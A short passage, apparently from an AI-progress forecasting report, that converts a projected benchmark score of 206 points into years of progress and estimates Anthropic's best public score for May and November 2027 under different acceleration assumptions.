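Few readers know what 206 points means, so it helps to also express the forecast as about 2.4 years of progress at the old pace (range 1.5 to 3.9 years). Converting it into a time horizon would be a mistake because, at five points per doubling, a gain of 32 points would multiply the horizon by almost 90, and METR has no tasks that could check the result.

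The assessor should also forecast Anthropic's best public score, which outsiders can check on time even if Anthropic has not released its best model by November 2027. If the release gap stays the same, that score should be about 187 in May 2027 and about 200 in November. The May figure would be about 183 if the acceleration is 1.3 and 194 if it is 3. Each score has an error of about four points, so the May result could help rule out one end of the acceleration range but would do little to distinguish values near the middle.
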